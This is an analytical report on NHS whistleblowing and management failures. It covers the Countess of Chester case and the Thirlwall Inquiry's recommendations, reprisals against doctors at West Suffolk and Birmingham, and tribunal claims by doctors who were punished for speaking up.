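The GMC tells doctors to report colleagues who may be dangerous, so it probably would not have struck off a paediatrician for an honest suspicion. But its investigations can take years, during which the doctor has to disclose the case to employers and live with the uncertainty. The threat of an investigation could frighten even a doctor who was confident of being cleared. It did not silence the Chester consultants, who had each other's support, but a lone doctor might have given up.

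### Ten months before the police

The consultants signed the apology but kept asking for a police investigation. In late April 2017 a senior Cheshire detective heard about their concerns through the local panel that reviews children's deaths. In early May Chambers wrote to the chief constable to ask for an investigation, and executives met the police again on 12 May. The BBC (2024) reported that counsel questioned Chambers about the minutes of that meeting, which included a remark playing down the evidence, and that he denied discouraging the police from investigating. Chambers also apologised for a statement in the newspapers that counsel said had misrepresented the consultants' views. He called it "clumsy" and "disrespectful".

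Cheshire Police opened an investigation that month and first arrested Letby in July 2018. Harvey and Chambers left the trust that summer and autumn.

Before Letby was moved to an office job in July 2016, the trust left the consultants' warnings largely unanswered while babies were dying. After the move, she no longer worked with the babies, but the trust put pressure on the doctors who had accused her. The demand for an apology and the threats of referral have drawn much of the public anger. If Letby was guilty, though, the earlier failure to answer the warnings did more harm, and it happened when nobody was threatening the consultants.

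The later delay still did harm. Parents did not know that doctors suspected someone of killing or injuring their children. Memories faded, and investigators could not examine the deaths while they were recent. Managers also planned to return Letby to the unit, so the move that protected the babies might have been reversed.

### What Thirlwall found

Thirlwall's central criticism is that people "at all levels" failed to start safeguarding procedures at any point. People at the hospital understood safeguarding as a response to suspicions about a parent or carer, and nobody seems to have applied it to a member of staff.

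Suspicion would have been enough to start the procedures. Councils have an official who takes allegations against people who work with children and can bring the police and the employer together to decide what to do. Brearey or Jayaram could have called that official in 2015 or 2016 without the medical director's permission, and Harvey, Kelly or the college's reviewers could have called too.

The criticism therefore includes the consultants, even though they raised the alarm. Jayaram told the inquiry that he should have been braver. The consultants had concentrated on persuading their managers, as Bolsin's colleagues and the Solihull oncologists had, and waited for them to agree before involving anyone outside. But unlike the consultants, the executives had the authority to remove Letby and could take advice from the hospital's lawyers.

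Another procedure, known as SUDIC (Sudden Unexpected Death in Infancy and Childhood), did not require anyone to voice a suspicion. When a child dies suddenly and unexpectedly, it brings together doctors, the police and social services to find out why. The hospital did not use it properly for the deaths on the unit. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, Thirlwall recommends that NHS England immediately inform trusts that the process also covers babies who have never left hospital. If the hospital had followed it in June 2015, the police might have been looking at the deaths before the consultants settled on a suspect.

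According to Ham's summary, the report criticises the chief executive, medical director and nursing director for obstructing a police investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. Thirlwall described "an exercise in spin" to steer away from the police. She also found that the trust had not given parents information they had a right to, and had shared details about their babies with outside experts without asking for consent. She called the treatment of parents who were left uninformed for years "reprehensible". Her findings are those of a public inquiry, which by law cannot rule on civil or criminal liability.

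The CQC inspected the hospital in February 2016, the month Brearey finished his review. Thirlwall found that the CQC had not considered the data on deaths or asked the right questions. To make such data harder to miss, she recommended that by 31 March 2027 every trust have a way for its board to monitor all deaths of babies and children, and a fixed route for reporting worrying trends to senior managers. Each hospital with a neonatal unit should also name a person to enter and review its figures in the national system for monitoring baby deaths, and to report to the board at least every six months, or immediately if the figures showed that action was needed. The Bristol inquiry had found in 2001 that no one was responsible for this monitoring.

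### The executives' account

Jane Tomkinson, by then the trust's chief executive, apologised to the families at the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) for "the failings that led to the harm and death of children". The former executives conceded less. Their barrister told the inquiry that they had got it wrong and were sorry for the hurt this had caused. They accepted that the police should have been involved from the end of June 2016, and that they could have asked the police for advice even without evidence to present.

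In their defence, the managers said there was no guidance on what senior managers should do about an allegation that rested on "a gut feeling". This is only partly right. There were procedures for allegations against people who work with children, which includes nurses on a neonatal unit. But the consultants did not use them either, and the college's reviewers did not tell the trust to. Since so many experienced people failed to recognise that the procedures applied, the procedures were probably badly explained. Thirlwall seems to have thought so too, since she proposed a short protocol.

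The executives also warned against hindsight. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 13 September 2024* (2024), their lawyers described the managers, consultants and nurses as ordinary professionals and said that "words on pages" could not recreate their circumstances. The warning is strongest for 2015, when a run of deaths on a busy unit had many possible explanations and Brearey found it hard to believe the worst. It is much weaker for July 2016, when the consultants had already asked in writing for the police to be involved.

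The executives' concession begins at the end of June 2016, just after Baby O and Baby P died. It covers the ten months in which Letby was away from the unit but not the year in which the babies died. The executives and the inquiry disagree mainly about that year, and about whether the consultants' warnings were clear enough for managers to understand.

### Ham and the missing criticism of the board

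Ham thinks the report is too lenient on the trust's board, which had final responsibility for the quality of care. Nichol's evidence showed that the board had discussed the babies' deaths several times, and in July 2016 it held an extraordinary meeting and accepted the executives' plan. Yet Thirlwall, who heard evidence from board members, did not blame the board for the hospital's toxic culture or for the delay in calling the police, and her remedies are aimed at individual managers.

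One non-executive director objected because he thought Letby might be a danger to patients even under supervision. He raised this with the nursing director and kept the chair informed. Ham notes that the objector had once been chief executive of a local council. Councils run children's social services, so he may have had more experience of safeguarding than his colleagues, or he may just have been more stubborn. The other directors sided with the chair.

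As a partial explanation, the Thirlwall Inquiry notes in its chapter on managers that the non-executives included accountants and people from business, and that the trust's annual reports strongly emphasised finance. Ham argues for more clinical expertise on boards, and for training in safeguarding and reading clinical data.

Ham's criticism is persuasive because the Chester directors knew that consultants were worried about a particular nurse, and one of their own members told them the plan was unsafe. The boards in Bristol and Solihull, by contrast, had heard little from their executives. The Chester directors could have insisted on calling the police. But the medical director and the nursing director were also telling them that the matter was being dealt with, and few part-time directors will overrule both on a clinical question.

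Nichol defended his chief executive at the hearings, saying that Chambers's treatment of the paediatricians did not meet the threshold for failing the "fit and proper person" test for directors. Francis had wanted to try this test before considering the regulation of managers. If a chair can apply it to these events and find no failure, the test does little to protect staff who speak up.

### The Suspicion of Deliberate Harm Protocol

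Thirlwall made 17 recommendations, including electronic locks on insulin and cameras in cots so that parents can watch their babies remotely. Recommendation 9 deals most directly with the managers' conduct. It requires NHS England to produce, by 31 March 2027, a one-page protocol for managers to follow when someone suspects that a healthcare professional has deliberately harmed a patient.

Under the first clause, it is irrelevant whether the manager believes the allegation or whether the person making it is sure. This removes the two main reasons for delay at Chester, since Kelly and Harvey did not have to be convinced and Brearey did not have to wait until he was certain.

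Under the next clause, managers must act immediately on any concern or suspicion of deliberate harm raised in good faith, without waiting for the findings of a case review or an invited visit from a royal college.

The only exception, in the third clause, lets managers take no further action if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, but they have to record that assessment. A manager who dismisses a warning would therefore have to attach a name and a reason to the decision, which nobody at Chester did in the risk registers.

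The fourth concerns the suspected person. Under the protocol, moving that person is the likely way to protect patients while an investigation is pending. Brearey asked for this on the evening of 24 June, but Rees refused, and the hospital did not move the person until July 2016.

Recommendation 4 makes following the protocol a duty under staff employment contracts. Trusts must also train all staff and board members, including non-executives, to handle suspicions about colleagues.

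A rule that acts on mere suspicion can look unjust, but the reasoning behind it is the ordinary reasoning of risk. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is true, *H* the harm from leaving a guilty person with patients, and *C* the harm from moving an innocent one. Moving the person does less expected harm whenever

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

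If leaving a killer on a ward is 100 times as bad as wrongly moving a nurse to an office, moving the nurse is justified once the chance that the nurse is a killer exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A criminal court needs to be sure before it convicts, so a manager could be right to move a nurse even when the evidence is too weak for a conviction.

The same sum shows that the rule would mostly affect innocent people. Murders by healthcare staff are very rare, so most suspicions will be false. If one in 50 suspicions were true, trusts would move 49 innocent people for each guilty one. Phil Hammond, the doctor whose articles publicised the Bristol deaths, has written a long series in Private Eye questioning Letby's convictions. Substandard care kills far more babies than murder does, and the magazine warns that Thirlwall should not make such deaths more likely by deterring people from neonatal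 nursing. It also warns that new tests and checks on babies would probably produce more false accusations.

That objection is a reason to make the move do as little harm to the nurse as possible. A nurse who spends two weeks on other duties at full pay, while the police decide whether to investigate, loses much less than one who spends ten months in an office without a clear explanation. If the move takes longer, *C* rises, which raises the threshold. The long exclusions of the early 2000s suggest that trusts will not always act quickly.

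The protocol also applies only to deliberate harm, whereas the Paterson Inquiry proposed suspending staff over any perceived risk to patients. This narrower scope makes the low threshold easier to defend, but the protocol would not have helped in Bristol, where nobody thought the surgeons meant to hurt children. It probably would not have applied in Solihull until much later either, because Paterson's colleagues mostly believed they were reporting bad surgery.

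### The government's response

Yvette Cooper, the Health Secretary, apologised to the families in Parliament on the day the report came out. She said the government took the recommendations "extremely seriously" and would publish a full response later. NHS England had already issued a revised safeguarding framework in April 2026.

*The Secretary of State has apologised to families* (2026), the department's press release as reposted by the training organisation SAFEcic, lists the measures the government announced immediately. They include plans for cameras in neonatal units, new guidance on insulin, and a single public tracker of whether the NHS carries out recommendations from maternity and neonatal inquiries. The government also plans a scheme to bar senior NHS leaders who fail in their responsibilities. This would address the complaint, common since Bristol, that a doctor can lose the right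 to practise while a manager can move to another NHS job. Thirlwall also wanted managers to have a personal duty of candour to patients and colleagues.

A barring scheme punishes managers after the event. It may make some more careful, but it could also make a chief executive more reluctant to admit that an earlier decision was wrong. The protocol is more promising in this respect because it gives a frightened manager something safe to do on the first day.

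### The dispute over the convictions

Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms. The prosecution's medical experts said that someone had injected babies with air, and blood tests on two babies suggested that someone had given them insulin. The prosecution also relied on a chart that showed Letby on duty at every suspicious event the jury considered, and on notes in her handwriting that police had found. One note included the words "I am evil I did this". The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024.

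In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists, led by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee, said it had found no medical evidence of murder. It attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. Lee had co-written a paper on air in babies' blood vessels that the prosecution's experts relied on, and he said they had misread it. Other critics argue that the insulin test was unreliable for this purpose, and statisticians have objected that the duty chart left out events that happened when Letby was absent. Her defenders read the handwritten notes as expressions of distress at being accused.

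The CCRC can send a case back to the Court of Appeal if it sees a real possibility that the judges would quash the conviction, but it cannot overturn a conviction itself. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to make enquiries into one aspect of the original investigation, and the force opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Lomas reports in *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. In November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of the convictions over an alleged failure to disclose information about a prosecution expert (IBTimes UK, *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*, 2026). In early December the Metropolitan Police said its investigation was continuing.

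In September 2026, Ham wrote that police were separately investigating possible corporate manslaughter by the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers. They had arrested one person on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. The investigations and the arrest do not establish guilt.

### If the convictions fell

Shortly before the hearings ended in March 2025, Chambers, Harvey, Kelly and Hodkinson asked for the inquiry to be paused (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2025). The MP David Davis, who has campaigned on Letby's behalf, made a similar request. Thirlwall, the chair, refused, and said her report would find a total failure of safeguarding whatever the CCRC decided. She was right that this finding didn't depend on the CCRC's decision, but some of her other findings do depend on the verdicts.

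| Criticism | If the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions |
|---|---|
| Nobody started safeguarding procedures | Stands, because suspicion alone triggered the duty |
| Executives should have called the police by the end of June 2016 | Stands, and the executives accept it |
| The trust kept parents in the dark | Stands |
| The CQC did not examine the rise in deaths | Stands, and may become more serious |
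| Earlier action against Letby would have saved babies | Falls |
| Executives were wrong to demand an apology and mediation | Stands in part |

If the babies died of natural causes or poor care, removing Letby in 2015 would not have saved them, but that would not mean managers were right to wait. They would have left a failing unit open to very premature babies for a year, when a prompt outside investigation might have found the faults in its care. The managers would then share the blame with the consultants, who were responsible for much of that care and had directed attention towards Letby.

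The demand that the consultants apologise to Letby is the hardest to judge. If she was innocent, the consultants had wrongly suspected her of murder and may have owed her at least an apology. But the executives did not know in January 2017 whether she was innocent. They had an upheld grievance and two reviews that recommended further investigation, and they used the grievance to close the matter. That decision was unsound on the information they had, even if it happened to delay the prosecution of an innocent woman.

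Calling the police in 2016 would also have been in Letby's interests. Detectives could have interviewed staff while their memories were fresh, and sought independent medical advice before the hospital's doctors had spent a year discussing the case among themselves. That would have strengthened the case against her if she was guilty, but also given her a better chance of clearing her name if she was innocent.

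## West Suffolk and Birmingham: two trusts that had guardians

By 2018 NHS trusts had guardians, a national policy that promised staff no reprisals for speaking up, and guidance for boards on handling concerns about their own members. Managers at two trusts, in West Suffolk and Birmingham, were nevertheless accused of punishing doctors who spoke up. Both cases became public because something had gone badly wrong, so they can help explain how a guardian scheme fails but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

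In January 2018 the CQC rated West Suffolk Hospital in Bury St Edmunds "outstanding", a grade only seven general hospitals in England held. Its staff survey results were among the best in the country. The fullest account of what followed is Outram's *West Suffolk Review* (2021). Christine Outram, who also had other roles in the NHS, wrote it for NHS Improvement, then one of the national bodies overseeing trusts. She interviewed 45 of the trust's staff, 20 of whom had written to her first, and identified them only by letters or job titles.

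### An anaesthetist's injection

On 5 November 2017 a consultant anaesthetist, Dr A, had severe back pain while on duty. He left an anaesthetised patient with a more junior doctor, went into the next room and injected himself with magnesium and a painkiller. Two theatre workers objected. A trainee and another consultant offered to take over, but he refused and finished his shift. The patient was not harmed, but magnesium given this way can make blood pressure fall sharply, and Dr A might have been unable to respond to an emergency.

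Nobody reported the incident until March 2018. The next day the medical director and the director of workforce, who ran human resources, met Dr A and decided he could carry on with all his duties. They had not interviewed the theatre workers, arranged a health assessment or asked the opinion of the clinical director, the consultant in charge of anaesthetics. They did start an investigation under the national rules for doctors.

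The medical director also phoned the GMC. He told its adviser that the theatre worker who saw the injection had not been concerned, and that colleagues might have reported it in retaliation for a falling-out. He did not mention the anaesthetised patient. Based on this account, the adviser saw no grounds for a referral but asked the medical director to speak to the theatre worker and report back. The medical director never did, and later apologised.

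Several senior anaesthetists objected within days. The clinical director emailed twice to suggest leave for Dr A and got no reply. When he gave Dr A administrative work instead, executives told him he should not have. Another consultant, Dr E, rang the GMC's helpline and learned that hospitals often put a doctor on leave while they investigate such an incident. She told the medical director, who did not change his mind. Three consultants then went to human resources, where a manager implied that they should trust the process.

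The executives wanted to spare Dr A the stigma of exclusion. He had admitted what he did and seemed sorry, and four months had passed without another incident. But Outram concluded that the executives should have restricted his clinical work while they established the facts, which might have taken only a few days. In June the trust's investigator found that the injection could have put the patient at risk. The trust gave Dr A a written warning, and he moved to another hospital.

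### The email to the chair

Dr C, a former clinical director of anaesthetics, had taken her concerns to the medical director, the chief executive and the GMC. In July 2018 she emailed the chair of the trust, marked the message "In Confidence" and asked for a meeting. The chair forwarded the email to the chief executive without asking Dr C.

Four days after Dr C sent the email, the chief executive and the director of workforce met her. She expected to discuss how the trust had handled the injection, but they had prepared a list of complaints about her behaviour, mainly that she was undermining the medical director. According to Outram, nobody had raised these complaints with Dr C before. Dr C became very distressed, gave up several roles at the trust and later took two months' sick leave.

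In October she tried again, approaching the deputy chair, whom the trust's out-of-date policy named as the director responsible for whistleblowing. He and the non-executive who had taken over that role met her and took her seriously. Dr E had also contacted the new whistleblowing director, who arranged for the board to discuss her concerns in private. But the board relied on reports by the chief executive and the director of workforce, one of the two executives who had let Dr A carry on working. The reports left out some of what the anaesthetists had said.

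The deputy chair could not establish what had happened at the July meeting, so he commissioned an outside investigator. The investigator had to decide whether the executives had reasonable grounds for their concerns about Dr C, but not whether the allegations against her were true. One witness, an anonymous consultant, made allegations that nobody put to Dr C. In March 2019 the trust used the resulting report to open a disciplinary case against her. The deputy chair had listened to her as a whistleblower, but had inadvertently given the executives the material for that case. Nobody had separately investigated the concerns in her email.

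The executives had some grounds for complaint. Outram found that Dr C had once sent the medical director an intemperate email. Soon after the July meeting, Dr C told a few colleagues on WhatsApp that the only thing cheering her up was making "Quince House" suffer, by which she meant the executives. Managers could have spoken to her about the email when she sent it, but they waited until she had complained to the chair. One of the charges against her was that she had criticised the medical director's handling of the injection.

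### Fingerprints and handwriting

In August 2018 Susan Warby, aged 57, died in the hospital's intensive care unit. Staff had connected the wrong fluid to a line in her artery, and nobody noticed for more than a day. *Report States Treatment Of Staff Lacked ‘Fairness, Balance And Compassion’*, by Irwin Mitchell, the law firm representing her widower, Jon Warby, describes an anonymous letter he received that October, signed "Operating Theatre Staff". The writer blamed the error on a consultant who had injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, and alleged that "it was all hushed up". Dr A had been present at Warby's operation, but he was not responsible for the fluid.

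Staff and managers condemned the letter. The executives learned of it in December and thought it malicious. They had a duty to investigate a possible breach of patient data, but Outram found no sign that they had asked why someone would write to a bereaved man instead of using the trust's procedures. She thought the writer had probably believed there was a cover-up. The trust had kept Dr A's disciplinary case confidential, so theatre staff who had heard about the injection could not know that managers had dealt with it.

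The trust tried to identify the writer from the electronic records that showed Warby's address. It found that 201 staff had opened them, then cut the list to 131 and later to seven. Nobody could fully explain to Outram how this was done. One criterion was knowledge of the injection, so the search was bound to pick out people who had complained about it. Four of the seven had raised concerns about Dr A. The method also missed anyone who had copied the address from a paper label or used a shared login. Two of the suspects could not have posted the letter, because one was abroad that day and the other was in bed after surgery.

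In spring 2019 the trust asked the suspects for fingerprints and handwriting samples. All but one eventually refused to give fingerprints. The chief operating officer warned those who refused that failing to give an adequate reason could be "evidence which implicates you".

The director of workforce had already sent a handwriting expert an envelope that she thought had held a petition started by Dr C. In August the trust sent the expert samples from five suspects. He concluded that Dr C had more likely than not addressed the letter, a finding at the fourth of five levels of certainty on his scale. Nobody had told him that there were many more than five possible writers.

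The probability that Dr C wrote the envelope depends heavily on how many people could have written it. Suppose each possible writer was equally likely beforehand, and the likeness was five times as probable if Dr C wrote the envelope as it was if somebody else did. With five possible writers, the probability that it was Dr C is 5/(5 + 4), or 56 per cent. With 131, it is 5/(5 + 130), or less than 4 per cent.

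In September the trust expanded its disciplinary case against Dr C to include the accusation that she had sent the letter. She then hired her own expert, who concluded that the writing on the envelope was not hers. Outram did not think Dr C had sent the letter. Dr C had made all her complaints openly, and two directors were listening to her when the letter arrived.

The trust took legal advice and understood from it that fingerprinting was a known investigative technique. It also consulted Practitioner Performance Advice, the successor to the service that had advised Paterson's managers. The medical director told Practitioner Performance Advice that the seven had opened the records for "no clear and obvious reason", which was untrue of the five doctors among them. He told Outram that he had repeated what the director of workforce asked him to say and had not known it was wrong. The director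 of workforce admitted to Outram that she had known at the time that the doctors could explain their access.

### The guardian nobody told

West Suffolk's guardian took no part in these events, because neither the doctors nor the directors told him about them. He had attended the training and knew the policy well. Outram heard that the guardian would have logged the concerns and made sure the trust followed its procedure if anyone had come to him.

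Under guidance issued in May 2018, non-executives were supposed to inform the guardian in confidence when a concern involved a board member, ask for advice on the process, and tell NHS Improvement and the CQC. The deputy chair did not know about it. The guardian could have pointed out that trust policy required managers to keep a person's concerns separate from any complaint about that person's conduct. He could not have made the medical director restrict Dr A's work, but he might have helped to prevent the case against Dr C.

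Dr C had not used the words "speaking up" in her email, and the trust's leaders treated it as a dispute between colleagues. Outram thought the label should not matter. The National Guardian's Office (2021) agreed that organisations should respond to people in the same spirit "wherever, however and whoever they speak up to". But a scheme that relies on managers to recognise a concern is weakest when the concern is about them, because they are likely to see it as an attack.

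### Pressure from outside

In the summer of 2019 West Suffolk staff took their complaints to NHS Improvement's whistleblowing team, which alerted the CQC. In September the trust's senior doctors told the chair they had "grave concerns" about the executives' behaviour, and by early October the trust had abandoned the fingerprint request. The whistleblowing team's head of advocacy had also written to the chief executive in September, worried that the trust was looking for the letter's author instead of asking why the author had stayed anonymous. But after meeting the executives in October, he drafted a reply telling the whistleblowers that the investigation raised no "substantive governance concerns". He grew more worried as the CQC's inspectors passed on what they were finding.

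The Guardian newspaper reported the story in December. Most of the non-executives learned about the fingerprints from the press, and when they raised it at the board, they were told the matter was confidential because it was part of a disciplinary case. In January 2020 the CQC lowered the hospital's rating to "requires improvement", and the government announced the review. Outram judged that the only check that worked was two staff members going to NHS Improvement and the CQC. The trust dropped the case against Dr C about 20 months after opening it.

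When the review came out in December 2021, Craig Black, the trust's interim chief executive, said the trust was "truly sorry". West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's *Response to independent review findings* lists the changes it had made. The trust had appointed two new guardians, both with clinical backgrounds and dedicated time for the role, and its board now took their advice on how to handle concerns. Clinical directors had gained a say in whether to exclude a doctor. These changes correct specific mistakes from 2018, but the account of them is the trust's own, and a future chief executive could still misread a concern as a personal attack.

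### The allegations at Birmingham

University Hospitals Birmingham, which had absorbed Paterson's former trust, is one of the largest hospital trusts in England. In December 2022, BBC News reported in *Climate of fear putting patients at risk, say doctors* allegations by current and former clinicians that managers had punished them for raising safety concerns. One insider compared the trust to the mafia. Staff also described a dangerous shortage of nurses and said that some patients with blood diseases had died without treatment because of poor communication. The trust replied that it took patient safety "very seriously" and had a "high reporting culture of incidents".

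Birmingham's guardian, unlike West Suffolk's, knew that staff were unhappy. According to HSJ's *‘Climate of fear’ faces staff who voice bullying concerns at major trust*, the guardian warned that the trust was losing good staff and damaging confidence by failing to deal with alleged bullying and long-standing "dysfunctional behaviours". A guardian could do little more than warn. The National Guardian's Office (2022) called the reported treatment of staff unacceptable and said it would silence workers well beyond Birmingham.

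The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints that the NHS has failed to resolve, had also formally warned NHS England and other regulators about the trust in 2022. Tully (2023), a clinical negligence solicitor, notes that this was the first time the ombudsman had used the procedure. The local MP Preet Gill and Healthwatch, which represents patients, pressed for answers too. But it was the television reports that led the local NHS commissioning board to order an urgent safety review in December 2022, according to the consultancy iQ4U. Mike Bewick of iQ4U led that review, and separate reviews of the trust's culture and leadership followed.

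### What the Birmingham reviews found

Bewick published his first report in March 2023. In a statement released by NHS Birmingham and Solihull, the commissioning board, he said that the trust's services were safe and that he had confirmed some, but not all, of the BBC's allegations. But he was "disturbed" by how consistently staff described bullying. According to the Jersey Evening Post, they described senior leaders who were "overzealous and coercive" and staff reviews that served to "silence dissent". *Bullying, cronyism and a ‘corrosive’ culture* (Thomas, 2023) also quotes his finding that staff feared retribution for raising concerns.

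The review also followed the death of Vaishnavi Kumar, a junior doctor at the trust who took her own life in June 2022. Her father told the inquest that the Queen Elizabeth Hospital, the trust's largest site, was a "hypercritical environment". Bewick recommended a review of how the trust supported trainees and whether they felt able to speak freely. He also asked the culture review to address bullying concerns that senior doctors had raised in January 2023 (ITV News, *Review finds 'disturbing' reports of bullying and 'toxic atmosphere' at Birmingham hospitals*, 2023).

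Bewick's assurance about safety is hard to reconcile with his findings on fear, because a rapid review depends partly on what staff are prepared to report, and frightened staff report less. After the first report, 14 current or former employees came forward with further concerns about how the trust had been run. The ombudsman, Rob Behrens, had questioned the independence of the reviews before Bewick reported (Dyer, 2023, *Birmingham trust is taking a defensive approach to patient safety matters*). But the later culture review reached a similar conclusion about fear, and Behrens said in response that staff "do not feel safe raising concerns in case there are repercussions" (Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, *Ombudsman Rob Behrens comments on the University Hospitals Birmingham review*).

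Robert Francis, who had proposed the guardians, told the BBC that a perception of bullying could do as much damage as the reality. That is true for reporting, since a nurse who expects punishment will keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified. But for the doctors who said managers had retaliated against them, it mattered a great deal whether the accusation was accurate.

### Twenty-six referrals to the GMC

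Some of the trust's doctors said that managers used referrals to the GMC to intimidate them. According to BBC News' *Birmingham hospital trust declared war on me*, the trust had referred 26 doctors in a decade. The GMC took no action in any of these cases, the BMA's *‘Corrosive culture’ of bullying remains in parts of NHS* reports. (A speaker at the doctors' union said that all 26 had come in a single year, but the BBC's longer period is more plausible.)

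Twenty-six is not obviously a high number of referrals for a trust that said it employed 3 per cent of the NHS's doctors. It is much stranger that none of the 26 doctors received a sanction or a warning. Nationally, one in three doctors referred by an employer between 2012 and 2020 received one. At that rate, about nine of the 26 would have. If the cases were independent, the probability of none would be (2/3)²⁶, or about 1 in 38,000.

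Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the figures cannot show why managers made the referrals. A trust would produce many failed referrals if it wanted to frighten its critics, but also if it referred doctors too readily out of caution or prepared its cases badly. The doctor suffers whatever the reason. According to a BBC article archived by News Sniffer, a Birmingham surgeon, Mr Watkinson, waited six years from his first suspension for the trust to apologise. The apology came after the GMC had closed his case without action.

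### Tristan Reuser

An employment tribunal examined one of the trust's referrals in detail. The trust dismissed Tristan Reuser, a consultant eye surgeon, in 2017, and he sued. Employment Tribunals' *Mr T Reuser v University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust* (2021) records his claims that the dismissal was unfair, that it broke his contract, and that the trust dismissed him for making a protected disclosure. In 2018 the judge upheld the first two. The trust appealed and lost, and HSJ's *Judge throws out Shelford Group trust’s bid to overturn employment tribunal’s ruling* reports that it then faced another hearing on whether it had dismissed him because of the disclosure. In 2021 the judge ordered the trust to pay £20,000 towards his costs.

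David Rosser, the medical director during the case, had since become chief executive. HSJ reported that the tribunal had found he gave the GMC misleading information. In the judgment itself, Employment Tribunals' *Mr T Reuser v University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust*, the judge called the referral "inaccurate and unfair" but did not find that Rosser had deliberately misled anyone. The judge thought a "predisposition against the claimant" and a lack of care were more likely causes. The trust had treated the charges as serious enough for dismissal because it thought Reuser lacked insight into what he had done, but the judge found that managers had misunderstood his comments.

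Unfair referrals can therefore happen without anyone plotting against the doctor. A manager who already thinks badly of a doctor may assume the worst meaning of an ambiguous remark and report it to the GMC as fact. West Suffolk's executives seem to have done something similar when they took Dr C's email as another attempt to undermine the medical director. Outram did not doubt that they believed this. A rule against malicious retaliation would do little to restrain such managers, because they do not think they are retaliating.

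### What had changed by 2026

The Birmingham trust had a new chief executive, Jonathan Brotherton, by the time Bewick reported. In University Hospitals Birmingham's *Response to review into patient safety* (2023), he accepted all 17 recommendations and emphasised that care was safe. By June the trust said in its *Response to the second phase review into patient safety* (2023) that it was "openly acknowledging and accepting our failings". It also had a new permanent chair, Dame Yve Buckland. Healthwatch Birmingham and Healthwatch Solihull's *Statement on the second review of patient safety concerns* (2023) welcomed this openness after the "denialism" of earlier years. The trust now offers staff a network of confidential contacts as well as a guardian, according to its *Freedom to speak up*.

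At both trusts, the clearest changes were in leadership and in support for staff who speak up. Fear of speaking up persists elsewhere. In July 2026, Wilkinson reported in *Senior doctors fear speaking up at hospital under patient safety investigation* that senior doctors at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge were afraid that raising safety concerns would harm their careers or achieve nothing, the same reasons staff had given Francis in 2015.

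## What the courts did for doctors who were punished

Doctors can sue a trust in an employment tribunal under the 1998 Act if it has punished them for speaking up. Raj Mattu, Chris Day and Susan Gilby all did. The shortest of their cases took nearly four years and the longest about 15, counting from the first warning to the last ruling or payment.

| | Raj Mattu | Chris Day | Susan Gilby |
|---|---|---|---|
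| Post | Cardiologist, Coventry | Junior doctor, Lewisham and Greenwich | Chief executive, Countess of Chester |
| First warning | 2001 | January 2014 | April 2022 |
| Left the trust | 2010 | August 2014 | June 2023 |
| Last ruling or payment | February 2016 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Money from the trust | £1.22 million or £2.5 million (reports differ) | None | £1.4 million |

### What a claimant must prove

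The claimant has to show that the warning was a protected disclosure, that the trust treated them badly, and that it did so because of the warning. The employment tribunal's judgment in *Dr Susan Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025) sets out how tribunals approach each point.

A disclosure needs enough specific facts to suggest wrongdoing or danger, but some of those facts can come from the setting. If a nurse takes her manager to a ward, points at needles left lying around and tells him he is breaking safety rules, she has made a disclosure. She doesn't have to use the word "whistleblowing". Bad treatment is also fairly easy to establish, because the test is whether a reasonable worker might see it as a disadvantage.

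Causation is the hard part, and the test depends on what the trust did. The warning must have been the only or main reason for a dismissal, but for lesser treatment it need only have had more than a trivial influence on the decision. Suppose a medical director acts against a consultant 30 per cent because of her warning and 70 per cent because she has fallen out with her department. She should win if he blocks her promotion but lose if the trust dismisses her for the same reasons. She might still win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but when Gilby sued, compensation for those claims was capped at a year's pay or £93,878.

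The evidence about a trust's motive is mostly in its files and in what its managers know. By the time a trust dismisses someone, there is usually also a record of bad relations, some of it produced by the dispute over the warning. Judges can treat how someone complained as separate from the complaint itself, although the Court of Appeal has told them to be cautious about this. A trust could cite something like Dr C's intemperate email at West Suffolk.

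Some rules help the claimant. The employer must be prepared to explain why it treated the worker badly, and if its explanation fails, the tribunal may infer that the disclosure was the reason. In *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017), which concerned a cardiologist dismissed in 2012, the Court of Appeal also held that a trust cannot defend itself by saying it honestly believed the warnings were not protected. Otherwise a manager could escape liability by refusing to recognise a disclosure.

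El-Balad's *Whistleblowing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Supreme Court stopped employees from suing individual managers over a dismissal. An earlier ruling had let them sue the managers responsible as well as the employer, and they had to meet only the easier test of showing that their whistleblowing influenced the dismissal. They must now bring an unfair dismissal claim against the employer alone. Managers can still be liable for what they do before the dismissal.

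### Raj Mattu

Mattu objected to a cost-cutting policy of putting five beds into bays designed for four. According to Ashfords' *Sacked cardiologist who blew whistle on overcrowding at hospital wins employment case*, an account by his own solicitors, a 35-year-old patient died because staff could not get lifesaving equipment to him in a crowded bay. Mattu and two senior nurses filed a formal incident report. He thought the trust had failed to respond properly, so he spoke to the BBC.

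The trust suspended him on full pay for eight years and dismissed him in 2010. According to Machins, another law firm, the tribunal heard that the trust had made more than 200 allegations about him to the GMC, which rejected them all. The 2005 rulebook, with its warnings against long exclusions, came into force about three years into his suspension, but the suspension continued.

He won claims of unfair dismissal and discrimination after a trial that lasted much of 2013. Neither claim requires proof that whistleblowing was the main reason for the dismissal. Machins notes that the tribunal rejected part of his case, even though he had a formal incident report, a patient had died and 200 allegations against him had failed.

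Newspaper headlines from February 2016, collected by the cardiologist's barristers' chambers, 3PB, put his compensation at £1.22 million, while Machins puts it at £2.5 million. The larger sum may include tax. The public also paid him for the eight years in which he did not see patients.

### Chris Day and the trainee's second employer

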